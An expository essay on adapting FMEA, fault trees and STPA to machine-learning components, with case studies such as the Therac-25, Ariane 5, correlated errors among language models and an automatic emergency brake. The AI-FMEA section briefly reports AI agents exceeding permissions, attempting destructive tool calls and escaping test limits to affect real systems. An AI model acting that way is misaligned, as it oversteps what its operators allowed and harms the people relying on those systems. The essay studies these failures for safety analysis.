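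Three identical units supplied the flight computers with data such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle grows too large, so the computers responded to a high reading by lowering the nose. The computers compared the angles from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two readings differed greatly from the others, the computers used a previously stored value for 1.2 seconds.

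This worked well against a single false reading, or spike, but could fail when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the remembered value expired. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 sends a spike of 50 degrees. If the computers accept it, the average is 26 degrees, and they act as though the aircraft were about to stall.

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when unit 1 began to send spikes. Its processor was probably labelling one quantity's value as another's, and the unit sent the false angles as valid data, with no fault message. Two minutes later the computers commanded a pitch-down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the pitch-down threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

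Airbus used peer reviews, a system safety assessment, tests and simulations when it developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992, but none of them revealed the weakness in the algorithm. Northrop Grumman, which made the data units, had not identified the spikes in its safety analysis. The units could test themselves for almost every problem, including the failure modes that Airbus had identified, but none of those tests covered the spikes.

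A more thorough FMEA could well have included the row "sends intermittent wrong angle of attack, marked as valid", because an analyst can write that row without knowing how a processor might mislabel data.

The effect column would have been much harder to fill in correctly. The analyst would have seen that the computers compared three units and rejected outliers, and could reasonably have written "no effect". To find the pitch-down, the analyst would have had to follow two spikes through the algorithm and try different gaps between them. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) observes that FMEA is meant more for comprehensive coverage than for long causal chains. Here the chain ran from a mislabelled number through the memory rule and the averaging to the controls. FMEA allows an analyst to follow a chain that far, but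 its form requires only an effect. Simulating spikes at many intervals would have found the problem more dependably.

Even a correct row might not have changed the design. The investigators know of only three occasions when a unit behaved like this in more than 128 million hours of operation, so the failure's occurrence score would have been 1. With a severity score of 9 and a detection score of 10, the RPN would have been 90. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" because a worse outcome was very unlikely. One such event in 28 million flight hours was within the rate that the certification rules allow for a hazardous effect. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident.

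FMEA could probably have identified the hazardous output, but only an unusually persistent analyst would have identified the condition that triggered it. That analyst could at least have questioned the figure of 1.2 seconds, which was in the design. A trained detector contains no comparable number that marks where its good behaviour ends.

### Going through the outputs of a learned component

In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed classification FMEA (CFMEA), an early adaptation of FMEA for machine learning. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a method for identifying failure modes and levels of risk in the perception models of self-driving cars. Each row of the analysis covers one classification failure. For the brake, a row might list the failure "person classified as a signpost" and the effect "car does not slow down".

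With this method, the analyst can list every way a component can confuse one class with another. A component that sorts objects into ten classes has 90 possible confusions. Some matter far more than others, since confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian may not affect braking. But the list covers only hazardous outputs, so a row for a person classified as a signpost doesn't show which people the component will misclassify. The method's developers tried it on a case study in automated driving.

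*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) starts from functions. The car industry's handbook lists seven ways any function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. Campean and colleagues add an eighth, a function performed too early, and work out which categories make sense for which kind of output. For example, a speed limit read from a road sign is one of a fixed set of values, so it can be wrong or missing, but not excessive in the way a distance can.

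Their example is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. They treat the sign reader as a black box with two outputs, the speed limit and the distance to where it begins, and also consider the processing time. In one entry, the system reads the limit correctly but places its start too far away.

For the pedestrian detector, "intermittent" would prompt a row for a person it finds in one image and loses in the next, and "delayed" a row for a person it reports too late. The "delayed" row is awkward because a report is too late only if the car can no longer stop, which is an effect. Campean and colleagues advise against judging failure modes and their effects at the same time, because this can bias the judgement of the effects. They would solve the problem by writing graded time limits into the specification. For the brake, those limits would have to change with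 the car's speed.

### Going through the development process

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a Siemens presentation, Zeller says that AI-based systems are hard to divide into functional blocks that people can understand. Engineers at the self-driving company Torc and their colleagues responded by analysing how people make the model. Their ML FMEA, published in 2025, borrows from process FMEA, which manufacturers use to examine production steps instead of products. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Paul Schmitt explained the idea as "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model".

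The argument is fairly strong, because a step in a development process has an assigned purpose and a neuron does not. Data validation, for example, is meant to ensure that the data are accurate and complete, so a team can say in advance what would count as a failure. The team can also assign someone to prevent that failure, which it cannot do for a direction in a network's activations.

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides development into 11 steps, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing feedback from use. Its template already lists failure modes, causes and remedies, and the team using it adds the usual scores. In one row for preprocessing, the failure mode is insufficient processing of the data, the cause is poor handling of missing values, and the remedy is a standard procedure for cleaning data. The method also covers late data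 collection, which can leave a model with outdated information about, say, the season. A team applying the method to the brake might notice that all its pictures of pedestrians date from summer.

Going through the process can also separate causes that look the same in the detector's outputs. Krzysztof Pennar, one of the method's developers, gave the example of a team that finds a triggering condition and decides to improve its training data. The images may already be adequate, and the fault may be a systematic error in their labels. If annotators had regularly failed to mark people partly hidden behind parked cars, collecting more such images with the same mistake would not help. An analysis that includes the labelling might find this error, which a table of the detector's outputs could not reveal.

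ML FMEA therefore gets closer to internal causes than the two output-based methods do, but mostly in general terms. The remedy for insufficient data is to collect a wide variety of scenarios, especially rare ones, but a team still has to work out that these include people in reflective clothing. Some of the ready-made remedies also don't closely match the causes they are paired with. For the wrong choice of algorithm, the 2025 paper recommends tuning the settings automatically, which would adjust an unsuitable algorithm without replacing it. At the virtual event, Schmitt suggested more sensible remedies, such as training several kinds of model and comparing them.

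More seriously, a team can carry out every step as intended and still get a dangerous model. Emergent misalignment arose this way. The researchers trained on insecure code deliberately, and nothing went wrong that a process FMEA would ordinarily list. A good process makes many faults less likely, but it does not determine what the weights do together. At the event, the method's developers said it was not a silver bullet for unknown unknowns and that teams must still carry out a hazard and risk analysis.

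### Going through whole AI systems

By 2026, many learned components were language models that could use software tools and act on their own. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" for such systems, which sorts failures into four levels. The lowest level covers technical components and includes a model's wrong predictions. The next covers the loop in which an agent plans, acts and checks its work. The top two cover an agent's conduct, such as exceeding its permissions, and failures in networks of agents or in their oversight.

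Their summary table has 12 failure modes. For unsafe actions, the causes include ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions, an attempted destructive tool call is a warning sign, and the controls include an independent check on actions and a way to undo them. The table has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. Instead of a detection score, it describes the signals that would reveal each failure during operation, which is probably more useful when nobody has a sound basis for the numbers.

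Pan and colleagues also describe a failure that no single row of the table fully covers. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. They remark that no component appears to have failed in isolation. A team might find part of the problem through the rows for stale memory or unsupported statements, but the table has no row for a technician who trusts the answer. The higher levels add some interactions to the inventory, though the analyst still goes through them one row at a time.

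### Comparing the lists with later failures

These adaptations would be much easier to judge if someone had kept a dated copy of a completed FMEA table, waited for the system to fail in use, and checked whether the table already listed each failure. An evaluator would have to score outputs, triggering conditions and internal causes separately. Otherwise, the entry "misses pedestrian" would count as a correct prediction of every missed pedestrian, whatever triggered or caused the miss.

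The published evidence falls short of this. Campean and colleagues validate their categories on their own case study. Drivers had already complained that sign-reading cruise controls braked harshly for a wrongly low limit or missed signs altogether. Both problems fit the categories, but that does not show that the list would have predicted them. AI-FMEA includes a row for agents that escape the limits of a test and affect real systems, but Pan and colleagues cite several such incidents from earlier in 2026. Their three case studies illustrate statistical methods for analysing failures and do not test the table.

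ML FMEA has moved furthest towards practical use. The 2025 paper left a proof of concept to future work, and Schmitt called it "really conceptual" at the event. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) described the method as proven in practice and presented applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. Its abstract lists four contributions (new steps, clearer scoring criteria, a mapping to safety standards, and perspectives from several industries), none of which is a comparison with later failures.

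The developers suggest returning to the template after a failure in the field to see which entry the team neglected, and then updating the template. This is sensible, but unless the team keeps the old version, the update erases the evidence of whether anyone foresaw the failure, because the updated table will list it either way.

One of the steps added to the template in 2026 is the construction of ground truth, the correct answers from which a model learns. The original 11 steps did not include this separately, although Pennar had used labelling errors as an example of what the method could uncover. A development process may be easier to divide into parts than a neural network, but its list of steps can also have gaps, and a team working through the 2025 template row by row would have had to notice this one itself.

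## Fault tree analysis

FMEA normally considers failures one at a time, whereas fault trees consider combinations of failures. Thomas explains that engineers in 1961 had no method for finding every combination of failures that could accidentally launch a missile. Bell Laboratories designed fault trees to find those combinations, identify the most likely ones and check whether the individual parts were reliable enough.

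### Gates and cut sets

The analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. If several causes must occur together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, and stops at basic events, which the tree does not break down further. A small tree for the emergency brake looks like this:

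- Car does not brake for a person in its path (AND)
  - Driver does not brake in time
  - Automatic system does not brake in time (OR)
    - Radar loses track of the person
    - Camera sends no usable image
    - Detector reports no pedestrian for too long
    - Braking rule discards a correct detection

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. This tree has four minimal cut sets, each pairing the driver's failure with one of the four technical events. Because the driver's failure is in all of them, anything that makes drivers less attentive weakens the protection against every technical problem. The analyst should also ask whether one cause, such as low sun, could make both the driver and the camera fail.

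The tree contains only what the analyst has thought of. An analyst could easily omit the last event on the list, because the braking rule is working as written when it discards the detection. Thomas points out that the method gives little guidance on finding causes and has no rule for when to stop. He also notes that many completed trees are later found to omit important events. One tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system covered a missing alert, but not an alert that the air traffic controller doesn't notice.

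### Probabilities and shared causes

An analyst who knows the probability of each basic event can use the gates to calculate the probability of the top event. When the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate with two such causes, of probabilities p and q, the result is p + q − pq, which is close to p + q when both are small.

Suppose the radar and the camera's detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. The braking rule requires both to detect the person, so a miss by either one prevents automatic braking. A fault tree represents this with an OR gate, and the system fails for about two pedestrians in 1,000. If the designers instead let either sensor trigger the brakes by itself, braking would fail only when both missed the same person. The fault tree would then have an AND gate, and the probability of failure would drop to 0.001 × 0.001,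 or one in a million. Ghost braking would be more common, though, because a false detection by either sensor would be enough to stop the car.

The figure of one in a million depends on independence, which means that a miss by one sensor tells us nothing about whether the other will miss too. But a person stepping out from behind a parked van is hidden from both. Reliability engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, written β, which is the share of each part's failures that come from a cause affecting both parts. If p is the probability that one sensor misses a person, the probability that both do is roughly

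P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. Both sensors therefore miss about one pedestrian in 10,000, 100 times as many as if they failed independently. Shared causes account for almost all of these misses. Adding a third sensor that the parked van also blocks, or eliminating every miss that affects only one sensor, would make almost no difference. The result depends mainly on β, which is usually much harder to measure than p.

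### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdoses or their complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

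To produce X-rays, the machine needed a beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. The beam struck a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved either the target and filter or the magnets for electron treatment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on without the filter in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL left much of that protection to software in the Therac-25.

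AECL drew up a fault tree in March 1983. AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the analysis. The tree included computer errors, but apparently only those caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ and "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justifying either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates as low as life-critical software requires.

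These entries nearly describe the hazardous output that later killed patients. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons, and completed the form within eight seconds. The software was setting the machine's magnets during those seconds and checked for changes only at the start. One part of the program kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. AECL's engineers ran tests for a day but could not reproduce the problem. Three weeks later, the machine burned a second patient. The hospital's physicist and the operator then reproduced the problem by practising the correction until they could make it fast enough.

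An analyst in 1983 would have had to ask what happens when an operator edits the form during a particular eight-second window to list that triggering condition. Nothing in a fault tree would have led the analyst to that question, and the assigned probability discouraged anyone from looking further.

AECL made a similar mistake after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. It suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, redesigned the switch assembly, and told hospitals that its analysis showed the hazard rate had fallen by at least five orders of magnitude. But it had never reproduced the fault, and Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns that December, the hospital did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because of AECL's claim. The machine overdosed a second patient there in January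 1987, through a different programming error from the one in Tyler.

The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler error. Students learning to use one at the University of Chicago often blew its fuses, and a physicist traced this to the same editing mistake. The machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from coming on, so nobody was hurt.

After the accidents, AECL did a new safety analysis using both FMEA and fault trees. This time it treated any combination of software faults as a single event and assumed that software would do nothing to limit the damage. It also gave every software event the same generic failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's history. One rate cannot be right for every kind of software error, but this one was useful because it was high enough to require a safeguard that does not depend on the software. If each of the 11 installed machines ran for 2,000 hours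 a year, a dangerous error would occur about twice a year among them. With a safeguard added through an AND gate, an overdose would require both the software and the safeguard to fail. An interlock that works 999 times out of 1,000 would reduce the rate to about one overdose in 450 years.

The analysis led to ten hardware changes. The most important were interlocks to back up the software's control of the beam's energy and of the magnets that spread the beam. An outside consultant inspected the code for these two functions and found no errors but could not be confident that it was reliable, which was a further reason for the interlocks.

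Neither fault tree analysis found the bugs. The second was still far more useful because the analysts assumed that the software could do anything and asked what would protect the patient if it did. Leveson and Turner draw the same general lesson, that engineers must make the whole system safe despite software errors. To do that, an analyst only needs to name the hazardous output.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

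A second safeguard helps only if the error that disables the first does not also disable the second. The Ariane 5 rocket had two units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units shut down about 37 seconds after launch, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single calculation. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, useful only before lift-off, tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup shut down first, and the active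 unit followed within one 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

A fault tree represents the loss of both units as an AND gate. Multiplying two small probabilities may have been reasonable for random hardware faults, but for this error β was 1 because the units ran the same program on nearly the same data, so the second unit added no protection.

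An analyst could have included "software error stops both units" as a basic event without knowing which calculation would fail. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the gap to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board recommended assuming software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

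Copies of a neural network have the same weaknesses. A car could have two cameras, each feeding its own copy of the pedestrian detector. A cracked lens would affect only one copy, but both copies would probably miss a person crouching to tie a shoelace.

### Programs written separately

One remedy is to use different software in each unit. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, voting makes errors very rare.

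Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

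About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. The angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. Separating the teams more strictly would probably not have helped, because the specification was clear and some parts of the problem were harder than others.

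The programs were short and addressed a single problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, but not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misrepresented it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Models from several vendors wrote programs in three languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common shared mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs calculated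 the circle through all three, which can be larger. Changing the model or the language often did not prevent this.

Voting still helped, as groups of three programs that voted failed 131 tests on average, compared with 387 for individual programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Without that program, the average for individual programs would have been about 173.

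*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

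### Different AI models, the same mistakes

Learned components from different companies may make the same mistakes, because they often learn from similar data. Most measurements of these shared mistakes concern language models, which developers increasingly use to check the work of other language models.

When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If models vote, a shared wrong answer can win a majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports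 that a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90% of the time. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98% of the questions.

A fault tree needs the probability that all the models fail on the same input. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would have been expected if their errors were independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. Some of these may reflect a wrong answer key or a mistake in the automatic grading, either of which would look like an error that all the models share.

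Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three detectors each miss three people out of 100, and each pair of detectors has one miss in common. If that miss is the same person for every pair, all three detectors miss that person, and an AND gate over them has a probability of 1%. If it is a different person for each pair, the remaining detector finds that person, and the probability is zero. The pairwise figures are identical in both cases. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of problems, less than half the observed rate.

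For two models, the correlation is enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both are wrong as

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of one in 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this again gives about one in 10,000.

Gorbett and colleagues used the formula to test the common advice to choose a checker from a different model family. They had pairs of models judge false claims, and read each model's judgement from its activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the activations, the share rose slightly. The models made many errors, so the formula's first term,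 which doesn't depend on correlation, was large. For components that fail once in 1,000 times, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint failures by more than a quarter. Diversity therefore helps more when components are already reliable, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it is also harder to achieve in that case.

None of these studies measured pedestrian detectors. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles, so they probably share fewer errors than two language models do. Two camera-based detectors trained on similar street scenes would be more comparable to the language models. In either case, an analyst who doesn't measure β has to guess the most important number.

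### What "misses one in 1,000" means for a network

The remaining difficulty is estimating the probability of a single basic event, such as "detector reports no pedestrian". Valves from one production line wear out at different times, and engineers can estimate how many will fail in a year of normal use. A trained detector, by contrast, normally gives the same answer to the same image every time. A miss rate of one in 1,000 is the proportion of people it missed in a particular collection of images or drives, so the rate depends on that collection as much as on the network.

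Suppose the detector misses one child in 100 and no adults, and one in ten pedestrians in the test is a child. Its measured miss rate is one in 1,000. Outside a school, where half the pedestrians are children, it misses one pedestrian in 200. The miss rate in the fault tree is then too low by a factor of five, even though the network hasn't changed or broken.

In the same example, failures can be correlated without any single event that disables both sensors. Suppose the radar also misses one child in 100 and no adults, and that for any given child the two sensors fail independently. Together they miss one child in 10,000, which is one pedestrian in 100,000 under the test conditions. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give one in a million, which is too low because both sensors miss only children.

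Small changes in the input can greatly change such rates. Chen gave models the same graduate-level science questions in two formats. The share of questions that every model got wrong rose from almost zero with multiple-choice answers to 12.7% when the models had to write their own. The effect was even starker for Ariane's software, which had worked well on Ariane 4's trajectories but stopped both units on the first flight of Ariane 5.

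Successive camera images raise the same problem. If misses were independent from one image to the next, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 would have a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of missing the same person five times in a row. But a person who looks unusual in one image will usually look much the same a tenth of a second later. An analyst who put five images under an AND gate and multiplied the probabilities would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of missing the person in all five.

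### Putting a learned component into the tree

The simplest approach is to treat a miss by the detector as one basic event, with the measured miss rate as its probability. This is reasonable for comparing designs under the test conditions but, like a single occurrence score in an FMEA, it does not show which people the detector misses.

A better approach is to replace that event with an OR gate over different conditions. One branch might combine "the pedestrian is a child" with "the detector misses the child", and others might cover darkness or people in reflective clothing. The analyst can then adjust how often each condition occurs for a school street or a motorway. The analyst can also calculate the chance that both sensors fail under each condition, where independence is more plausible. Somebody still has to think of the conditions, and some analysts add causes from an STPA to the tree.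 The tree will always need a last branch for conditions that nobody has listed, and analysts cannot estimate its probability from the tree.

An analyst could also try to continue the tree inside the network. Experiments that silence parts of language models fit this format well. The four neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B form a minimal cut set for the model's collapse, and a super weight is a cut set with one member. But a cut set is a set of part failures, and when the detector misses the crouching person, there is no failed part to put at the bottom of the tree.

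Alternatively, the analyst can assume, as AECL did in its second analysis, that the component can produce any output at any time, and look for protection that works regardless. For the brake, this could mean letting the radar slow the car by itself, or limiting the car's speed where pedestrians are common. Finding such protection is harder than it was for the Therac-25, where an interlock only had to check a few physical quantities, such as the position of the turntable. No comparably simple device can check whether there is a person in the road, which is why the designers used a neural network.

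## System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)

An entry in an FMEA table or a fault tree normally describes a fault in a part. In STPA, the analyst starts with commands and works out when each one would be dangerous. Nancy Leveson based the method on an accident model called STAMP, which attributes accidents to inadequate control. A broken part can make control inadequate, but so can a missing requirement, a misleading display or pressure to save money on maintenance.

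### Accidents as inadequate control

In STAMP, safety means keeping the system's behaviour within limits called safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical reactor. Controllers, which can be programs, people or organisations, enforce these limits. They send commands, called control actions, and receive feedback about the results. A controller's control algorithm determines which command it gives for each state of its process model. For a person, the algorithm consists of training, procedures and judgement.

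Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which use the engines to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Their process model was wrong on this point, so a command that would normally have slowed the aircraft made it speed up and hit a highway embankment.

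An analyst using STAMP then asks how the process model came to be wrong. Leveson does this for the operators of the Moerdijk chemical plant, who increased the heat when the reactor was already too hot. They thought it was starting up too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Like the plant's designers, they believed that the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. Tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. An investigator who blamed only operator error would have had no reason to recommend new tests.

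### Losses, hazards and the control diagram

STPA has four steps. In the first, the people concerned agree on the losses they want to prevent, and the analysts work out which hazards could lead to them. For the emergency brake, the loss is death or injury, and there are two hazards:

- H-1: The car does not brake for a person in its path.
- H-2: The car brakes hard when nothing in its path requires it.

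Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the car must brake for a person in its path". Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to notice in a long one.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that places controllers above the things they control. Commands run down and feedback runs up. The brake has two controllers, and the car and its brakes are at the bottom.

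| Controller | Commands | Process model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Press or release the pedal | Whether someone is in the road, and whether the car will brake by itself | View of the road, movement of the car |
| Braking rule | Apply full braking, release the brakes | Where the object ahead is, how soon the car will reach it, and whether it is a pedestrian | Radar, and the camera by way of the detector |

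The detector gives no commands, so in this diagram it is part of the braking rule's feedback. An arrow means only that a path for information exists, not that the feedback is true or that the car obeys the commands.

Drawing the diagram can reveal a problem before the analysis itself begins. Here, the driver gets no feedback about what the detector has found, so they cannot tell whether the car is about to brake.

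### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst looks for contexts in which each command would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The analyst has to specify the context because a command that was unsafe in every context would not have been included in the design. Full braking, for example, is appropriate when a pedestrian is ahead but dangerous on an empty motorway.

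Thomas gave this step a formal structure. An unsafe control action has four elements,

(SC, T, CA, Co)

where SC is the source, meaning the controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and Co is the context. Thomas used only two types, "provided" and "not provided", and recorded wrong timing in extra columns. The later handbook by Leveson and Thomas uses all four. A context is a combination of conditions, each of which pairs a variable with one of its values, such as "road surface: wet". A combination of the four elements counts as unsafe only if it can cause one of the listed hazards.

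This structure lets an analyst, or a computer, write out every combination. The braking rule has two commands, to apply full braking and to release the brakes. Suppose the analyst names three context variables:

- pedestrian: present, absent or unknown
- speed: below 30 km/h, 30 to 60 km/h, or above 60 km/h
- road surface: dry or wet

There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 contexts. Two commands, four types and 18 contexts make 2 × 4 × 18 = 144 rows, and the analyst has to judge each one. Two that turn out to be unsafe are:

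| | Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Braking rule | Does not provide | Full braking | Pedestrian present, 30 to 60 km/h, wet road | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | Braking rule | Provides | Full braking | Pedestrian absent, above 60 km/h, wet road | H-2 |

Many rows need little thought. Withholding the brakes is harmless in all six contexts without a pedestrian. If the car uses one brief signal to start braking and another to release the brakes, neither signal has a duration, so the 36 rows about wrong duration can be removed. The rows for a late or early release cover the same danger.

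The rows in which the pedestrian is "unknown" are more revealing. Thomas uses the completed table to check whether a safe control rule exists at all. Write H_P for "giving this command in this context leads to a hazard", H_NP for "withholding it leads to a hazard", and R for "the controller must give it". A safe rule has to satisfy

H_P ⇒ not R

H_NP ⇒ R

If H_P and H_NP are both true in some context, no rule can satisfy both lines. Thomas's example is a door controller on a moving train with a fire on board. Opening the doors could let passengers fall out, but keeping them closed traps passengers with the fire. One solution is to give passengers a way into the next carriage and stop the train quickly.

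The brake has the same kind of conflict. When the braking rule cannot determine whether the object ahead is a person, full braking may cause H-2 and withholding it may cause H-1, so the designers need another option, such as gentler braking. Leveson and Thomas say that a context should describe the true state of the world and not what a controller believes about it, which would rule out "unknown". Removing "unknown" would leave 12 contexts and 96 rows, but it would also remove the conflict from the table.

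### What the 144 rows cover

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is reasonable, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that should be given can be wrong only in its timing, duration or content. Leveson and Thomas count wrong content, such as too little braking, under the second type. Thomas adds that once a computer has generated the combinations, engineers only have to delete the harmless ones and never have to add any.

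Both statements hold only for the commands and variables that the analyst has named. Thomas acknowledges that the method is "not infallible" and depends on the user to identify the relevant variables and values. The 144 rows are exhaustive only for two commands and three variables.

The IIHS test of reflective clothing shows how much can vary within a single row of the brake's context table. According to Spivey (2024), three cars approached an adult-sized dummy at 40 km/h. The dummy wore one of four outfits under one of three levels of lighting, for 12 combinations. If the road was dry, all 12 fall in the row for a pedestrian present, a speed of 30 to 60 km/h and a dry road. Zino (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, reports that the Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, and did not slow down when it wore reflective strips. The Subaru hit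 it only once. That run combined reflective strips with dim lighting, according to Carrier Management (2025).

An analyst with the 144-row table would have known that failing to brake in this context is dangerous, but not that reflective strips make that failure likely. If a neural network reacts to an image feature that nobody has named, the car's behaviour depends on a context missing from the table.

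Adding clothing as a fourth variable, with the four outfits from the test, would expand the table to 576 rows without making it more informative, because failing to brake for a pedestrian is dangerous whatever that person is wearing. Thomas's variables determine whether a command is hazardous, whereas clothing affects whether the detector reports the person and therefore whether the hazardous command occurs. Even a perfect table of unsafe control actions would not need to include clothing. Triggering conditions like this belong in the fourth step, which has no table to complete.

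### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could occur, and how a safe command might fail to take effect, for example because the tyres slide on a wet road. Leveson and Thomas supply prompts, often called guide words. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller has sent it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. The process model may be wrong because feedback is false, late or missing, because the controller misinterprets it, or because the designers never provided it.

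One loss scenario for UCA-1 is:

> The car is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road. Thirty metres ahead, a person is crouching to tie a shoelace. The radar tracks an object, but the detector reports no pedestrian in image after image. The braking rule's process model therefore contains an object but no pedestrian, and the rule does not command braking. The driver has come to rely on the automatic brake and is looking at the dashboard.

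The scenario connects the detector, the rule and the driver, whereas an FMEA would probably put each in a separate row. Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who lists single causes at this stage is in effect doing an FMEA.

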